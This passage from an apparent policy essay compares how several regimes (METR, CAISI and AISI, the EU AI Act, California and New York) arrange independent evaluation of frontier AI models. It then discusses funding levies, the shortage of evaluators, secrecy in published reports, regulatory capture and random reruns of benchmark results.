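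| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who may publish | After a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | None in law | METR, after redactions | Damage to METR's reputation |
| CAISI and AISI | The institute offers and the developer accepts | Taxpayers | None for unreleased models | The institute, within its agreements | No specific penalty |
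| EU code and AI Act | The developer, or the Commission for its own checks | Usually the developer | Adequate access, and more for the Commission | The evaluator, within confidentiality | Fines for the developer |
| California | The developer, if it wants one | The developer decides | None | The developer | Fines for the developer |
| New York | The developer, if it wants one | The developer decides | None | The developer | Fines for the developer |

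None of the regimes in the table assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common pool, and only the EU's has anything like a repeat check. All the fines fall on developers. Unlike auditors in Gujarat, who could lose their certificates, AI evaluators have no licence to lose. New York City's hiring law shows that a duty to publish can achieve little when employers decide for themselves whether it applies. California and New York avoid part of that problem by defining which developers they cover, but they leave the choice of an outside evaluator entirely to the company.

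### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

Cost is the weakest objection to a common funding pool. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks, a trivial expense for a company that trains frontier models. A levy on large developers could fund the pool without letting any of them choose who gets the money.

Relying on whoever wants a good test to pay for it can also leave worthwhile improvements unfunded. Esposito and Zhang point out that the maker of a benchmark collects only part of the value it creates for everyone else. If an improvement costs $1 million and is worth $5 million to society, but the maker can earn only $500,000 from it, the maker won't make it. Public or shared funding can make up the shortfall.

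Qualified evaluators are harder to find than money. If ten developers each had four such assessments a year, the work would occupy about 24 full-time specialists, and repeating a fifth of the assessments would take another five. That isn't many people, but they would need the skills that developers pay most for, and they couldn't hold shares in the companies or plan to join them next year. Long bans on moving to a developer would keep them independent but might deter applicants. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, makes the related point in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

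Secrecy is a serious objection to full publication because some of it is justified. A full account of how a laboratory speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would be bad for the company and possibly for everyone. But a second evaluator or a government official could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the redacted parts support the conclusion. The company would have to trust one more reader, and it could no longer use trade secrecy to hide unfavorable findings.

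If a government chooses the evaluator, it becomes a target for influence. A regulator may favour its own country's companies or hire from them, and ministers can cut its budget after an unwelcome report. It may also come to rely on the people it oversees. METR, for instance, gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with AISI, while depending on developers for access. Some overlap is probably unavoidable because there are so few experts. Choosing evaluators by lottery leaves less room for favouritism than letting an official choose, provided that the list of eligible evaluators is public and nobody can secretly remove a name.

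A regulator could begin with published benchmark results, which are the easiest evaluations to repeat. It could select one in five at random, have an assigned team rerun them on the released models, and pay that team from the levy. This would require a few engineers but no access to trade secrets. It wouldn't cover models that developers haven't released, which may pose the greatest risks and which outsiders still need the developer's permission to test.
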